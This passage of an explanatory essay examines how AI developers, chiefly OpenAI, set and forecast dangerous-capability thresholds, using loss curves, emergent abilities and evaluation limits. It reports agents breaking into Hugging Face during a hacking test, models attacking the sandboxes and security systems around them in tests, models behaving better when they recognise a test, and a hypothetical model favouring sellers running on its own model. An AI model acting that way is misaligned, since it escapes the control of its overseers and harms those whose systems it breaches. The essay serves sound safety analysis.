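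OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in the autumn without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and the pause somewhat weakened its competitive position. It argues that the shared thresholds proposed by Altman and Brockman would stop careful companies from being put at a disadvantage in this way. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculates them with internal code.

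### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, whichever baseline it is compared against. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as if it has. In July 2025, the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it classified the system as High capability in biology and applied the safeguards for that level.

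Treating a model as having reached a threshold unless tests rule this out suits the tests that companies have. OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not prove that it has. For example, a model that cannot work out why a simple experiment failed is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through a whole project, but a model that can may still be unable to help with the other steps. As models improve, they pass more of these easy tests, and the company can no longer use them to rule out that a model has reached the threshold. More models are then treated as having reached it, including some that have not, so some scientists will be refused help that they should have received.

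The rule can bring stricter controls sooner, as it did with Astra. When OpenAI could not rule out on 7 August 2026 that the model had reached the Critical level, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and moved tests into isolated environments. If OpenAI had waited for its finding of 1 September, these controls would have come 25 days later.

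The rule still requires a written threshold. OpenAI could ask whether it had ruled out Critical hacking ability because it had defined what that meant, but no such threshold existed for the pension funds. For named dangers, the rule changes how a company should read an uncertain result. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift, but its interval includes the possibility that models more than double the chance of success on a typical laboratory task. OpenAI has not defined "meaningful" help numerically. If doubling that chance counts, the trial did not rule out meaningful help, and under its own rule OpenAI should keep the safeguards on.

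## Can risks be forecast from first principles, or must capability be measured first?

Before a company sets a threshold for a danger, someone has to decide that the danger needs one. Some people would reason from what attackers want, how computer systems fail and how developers train models, and prepare safeguards before any model can do the harm. Others would wait until a test on a model shows that the dangerous ability exists or is close, because people can imagine far more dangers than will arise. Developers do some of both. The disagreement is over how many resources to put into a danger that people have predicted but no test has shown.

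### The case for reasoning first

Analysts can study existing routes to severe harm through past attacks, but they can only reason about a new route until somebody uses it. Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches High if it makes an existing route much more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new one "with no ready precedent".

Safeguards also take time to build. In 2023, OpenAI gave this as its reason for forecasting, and it planned to study how dangerous abilities grow with scale and to draw up an internal "preparedness roadmap". Suppose protecting a model against theft takes nine months, and a test shows the need for that protection only two weeks before the planned release. The company must then delay the release by more than eight months or release the model unprotected. A forecast made a year earlier would have given it time to build the protection.

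Measurement also requires that the model already exist. If a company learns that a model is dangerous only by testing it, the dangerous model is already on its servers, where someone could steal it or it could act without permission. Testing can also cause harm directly, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

Testers can build a test only for a danger that someone has thought of. The economist who warned about the pension funds could see the danger without a test result because she knew how bond markets work and saw that many funds were taking advice from one source.

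### The case for measuring first

A capable team could think up a hundred plausible disasters in a week, more than any company could prepare for. It is also hard to tell which are likely, because most require several things to go wrong in turn.

The bond-market crash requires five steps. Many funds must adopt the same model, the model must give them the same advice, they must act on it at the same time, the market must be unable to absorb the sales, and the central bank must fail to step in quickly. If each step has a 0.8 chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a 0.5 chance for each step, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Two sensible people could easily differ by that much on every step, and neither could prove the other wrong.

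| Steps that must all happen | Chance if each is 0.8 | Chance if each is 0.5 | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 51% | 12.5% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 0.1% | 110 |

To forecast a disaster that takes several steps, a forecaster has to guess how likely each step is. Each extra step makes the disaster less likely and the estimate less reliable. A test result can replace one of these guesses with an observation. For example, suppose one step requires many copies of a model to give the same financial advice. If testers put the same question to a thousand copies and 970 recommend selling, the forecaster no longer has to guess about that step.

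Cohere, which sells language models mainly to businesses, leaves the risks of autonomous models out of its framework for similar reasons. It focuses on risks that people can already observe or measure, and considers research on the more speculative dangers too immature to base a policy on. This is more reasonable for Cohere than it would be for OpenAI, since the developers of the most capable models will probably face those dangers first. But autonomous models have since done observable damage in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and that evidence came only after the company had been harmed.

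People who reason first can also answer the objection that a chain of steps looks unlikely once the probabilities are multiplied. A 3% chance for one chain is a poor guide to the total risk, because there may be many chains. If twenty unrelated disasters each have a 3.1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 47%. The chains may also share a step. Dozens of imagined disasters require a model in training to reach the internet, so a company that blocks this step can prevent them all without estimating how likely each one is.

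### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review by many experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Governments and companies that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives, and a sudden jump in AI capabilities might leave no time to respond.

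The dilemma is easier to resolve for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones. Suppose the bond-market crash would cost $2 billion and a safeguard would certainly prevent it. The expected loss is about $655 million if the chance of a crash is 33%, and about $62 million if it is 3%. A $20 million safeguard is worth buying on either estimate, so the two sides don't have to settle their argument first, but a $200 million safeguard is worth buying only on the higher estimate.

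Reasoning alone can therefore justify keeping better logs, hiring an economist or blocking internet access during training, if these are cheap. Halting the development of a company's best model is very expensive, so a developer would naturally want a measurement first. Waiting for one is a problem, though, because some of the most expensive safeguards also take the longest to prepare.

### The Critical threshold for hacking, 2023 to 2026

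OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good test of both positions, because the company wrote it long before any model came close, and one has since crossed it.

| Date | What OpenAI wrote or concluded | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Reasoning; OpenAI called its risk levels speculative |
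| 15 April 2025 | "All software projects" becomes "many hardened real-world critical systems"; the second condition stays the same | Reasoning, after more than a year of using the framework |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | A few days of tests, and experts' assessments |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical | Further tests, including expert-led attacks on well-defended software |

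OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of danger through reasoning, since in 2026 Astra did much of what the company had described in 2023. OpenAI reports that in the expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The threshold's wording needed more revision than the idea behind it. Nobody could have shown that a model met the 2023 version, because nobody can test a model on all software, and a single program it failed to break would have kept it below the threshold. The 2025 version lets testers draw a conclusion from a sample of systems, but they must decide how many count as "many". OpenAI's published evidence for Astra mainly concerned one browser and one operating system. The company reached its verdict by weighing all the evidence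 together, so even the measured date depended partly on judgement.

Stronger evidence came in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. CNA reported that the company's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. This was in addition to the model's work on the Linux kernel. There was less reason to doubt that GPT-6 Cyber met the word "many" than there had been with Astra in September.

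Reasoning was less successful at predicting how capable a model must be to cause serious trouble. In 2023 OpenAI listed its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model. In 2025 it added that a High model, if it could also work for long periods without direction, might get around the sandboxes and monitors that contain it. The 2025 warning fits what happened in July 2026, when agents running on models that nobody had rated Critical broke into Hugging Face. A firm that expected serious danger only from Critical models would have overestimated the capability required.

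### Days of notice instead of months

OpenAI had to measure capability to learn when a model had become Critical. In the hypothetical case in its 2023 framework, the company learned six months ahead that a model would become Critical, but in reality it had almost no notice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company ran the decisive tests over a few days, reached its conclusion one night and announced it the next day.

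OpenAI had done better with the lower threshold, High. After its models' scores on hacking tests rose through November 2025, it began to plan as though each new model could reach High. The first model it treated as High came in February 2026. OpenAI had only extended a measured trend by a few months, but this modest forecast was enough to get some of the safeguards ready. The company does not appear to have published a similar forecast for Critical, which it could no longer rule out six months later.

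Even when to test can depend on a forecast. In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Under version 2 of its framework, staff apply the framework to a model still in training if forecasts and threat models suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. If they don't expect such a risk, they may not test the model until much later.

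### The missing safeguards

Neither the reasoning of 2023 nor the measurements of 2026 showed OpenAI how to make a Critical model safe. For High models, version 2 of the framework referred to security and safeguard standards, with examples in an appendix. For Critical models, it only required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified such standards, and OpenAI still had not done so when Astra arrived almost sixteen months later.

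OpenAI then had to set the standard after the model already existed. On 7 August it announced new controls on Astra and paused the internal work that did not meet them, while other work on the model continued. This satisfied the instruction to halt only if the controls it had just chosen already amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, while it was still rewriting the framework, and four days later judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

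OpenAI had already strengthened its protections against hacking with every release since February. When it tried a set of tricks for getting past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other filters were left to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable under a standard it had worked out in less than four weeks.

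The 2023 forecast gave OpenAI more than two and a half years to write down what a Critical model would require, and the company did not do it. This weakens the case for reasoning first in practice, though not in principle, because a correct forecast helps only if someone acts on it. The case for measuring first is no stronger, because a company that had waited for the August result before thinking about Critical models would have had to write both the threshold and the safeguards that same month.

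### How accurate were the forecasts with numbers?

Forecasters can identify the right danger and still be wrong about when it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. The panel predicted a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, but models reached 33%. Some of that gap could come from easier problems, because the benchmark's problems change over time and the forecast and the result may not refer to quite the same set.

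In a separate 2025 study, the institute asked biosecurity experts and practised forecasters about AI and epidemics. The typical expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level before 2030, but test results suggested that one already had by the spring of 2025.

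Measurement showed that the experts' date for the virology test in the study was at least five years too late. The study's most important number, their estimate that the risk would rise fivefold, still rests on expert judgement, because severe epidemics are too rare for any test to check it. Even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years.

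Forecasts that extend a measured trend can also be wrong. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Later models exceeded that trend. Errors in a doubling time compound. A company that planned its safeguards around the eight-month estimate would expect task length to grow fourfold in 16 months. If the doubling time were actually four months, task length would grow fourfold in eight months and sixteenfold in 16.

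In all of these examples, progress was faster than the forecasters expected. A few cases don't establish a rule, and failed forecasts attract more attention than accurate ones. Still, a developer that uses such forecasts to schedule its safeguards should probably plan for an earlier date than the middle estimate, because being ready six months late is usually worse than being ready six months early.

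### What a falling loss can and cannot predict

Developers can forecast a model's loss much better than any of these. During the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how much probability it assigns to the tokens that actually come next, averaged over text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions.

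Loss tends to follow the curve *L* = *c* + *a*/*Cᵇ*, where *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *c* is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers find by training small models. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. This works because the loss averages over so many tokens that chance variation on any one hardly matters, and because training directly reduces the loss.

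A specific ability may depend on very few of those tokens. Suppose one token in a million comes at a point where only a skilled hacker would know what to write next. If a new model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%, the loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2. The average loss falls by only about 0.000002, which is too little to notice on the curve, even though the model might have learned something dangerous.

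In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should share this measure and lists the losses at which the company saw new abilities. The figures come from tests on the company's internal code. The table's third column converts each loss into an average probability for the right token, assuming the company uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Average probability (geometric mean) | What OpenAI saw |
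|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that answered questions mathematicians had thought about for years. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities in the next range of loss but does not know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

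Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued from theory for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, made the same point about the published figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where. This is a problem both for anyone who hopes to derive a timetable from first principles and for a company that plans to measure each ability as it arrives, since the company first has to guess what to measure.

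### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability "emergent" if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

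Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will almost always fail, because the probabilities multiply, as they did in the five-step disaster.

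| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect 20-token answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The first column rises steadily while the second rises suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many of the sudden jumps turned into smooth curves when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Developers can likewise award points for each stage of an attack in a hacking test, and the scores may show progress long before any model completes the whole attack.

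Giving partial credit doesn't remove the problem for safety, because it helps only after someone has chosen the task. Some real harms are also all or nothing. An attacker who gets through only nine of a bank's ten defences steals nothing, so the damage can be sudden even when the ability behind it grew smoothly.

### Can loss serve as a warning?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, an approach that combines reasoning from first principles with measurement. Developers reason that new abilities will emerge, without claiming to know which, and measure how close their models are to the perplexity range where they expect them.

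The proposal's weakness is that a model's abilities can grow a lot while its loss barely changes. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in that time came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason before they answer. A warning system based only on loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

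Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI and catastrophic risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a product of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the company tested on a fairly small amount of text.

Nobody knows the floor, which is the lowest loss a model could reach. In OpenAI's figures, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.50, the models have removed about half of the avoidable error, and if it is 0.65, they have removed about two thirds. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger jump in intelligence. The loss curve would then flatten during the period when the models were changing fastest.

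He also makes his own forecast by analogy. OpenAI's models had tried open mathematical problems for more than a year before an upgraded model suddenly began to solve one after another. He thinks the same could happen in research on training methods as soon as 2027, because that field also has a history of simple ideas that everyone missed for years. He admits that this research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and computers however clever the researcher is. The argument gives OpenAI a good reason to prepare, but it is hard to put a probability on the forecast.

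### How much can a measurement tell?

The case of GPT-4 suggests that capability tests can greatly underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI says the model could already make good use of written step-by-step reasoning, and that this led the company to develop training that draws the ability out. People who tested GPT-4 in early 2023 could not have used methods that nobody had invented yet, so the model's true limit was probably well above their results.

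Tests also run out of hard tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. To find that length, testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly all the tasks they have, the results can't distinguish a limit of 20 hours from one of 200, so they can't help a developer whose safeguards depend on that difference.

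Longer tests take a lot of expert time to make. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours, and had three people attempt each one to establish the time, it would need 24,000 hours of expert work. That is about twelve years for one person, and within months a new model might be able to complete most of the tasks. OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem after Astra got a perfect score on an existing hacking test. OpenAI's replacement test had only 20 flaws, so one or two lucky results could shift the score by five or ten percentage points.

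Measuring a model's ability also doesn't show what it will tend to do. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did, even though Astra was the better hacker.

Such a test is limited, however. OpenAI could write it only because it had seen agents do something similar in July, and a model that never attacks in that setting might still do so in another. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and Pachocki expects them to recognise tests more often as they improve. For the hospital's purchasing model, a developer would need to test whether it prefers sellers that run on the same model as itself. Measuring the model's ability would not lead a developer to that question, and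 so far nobody has a theory of model behaviour good enough to lead them there either.
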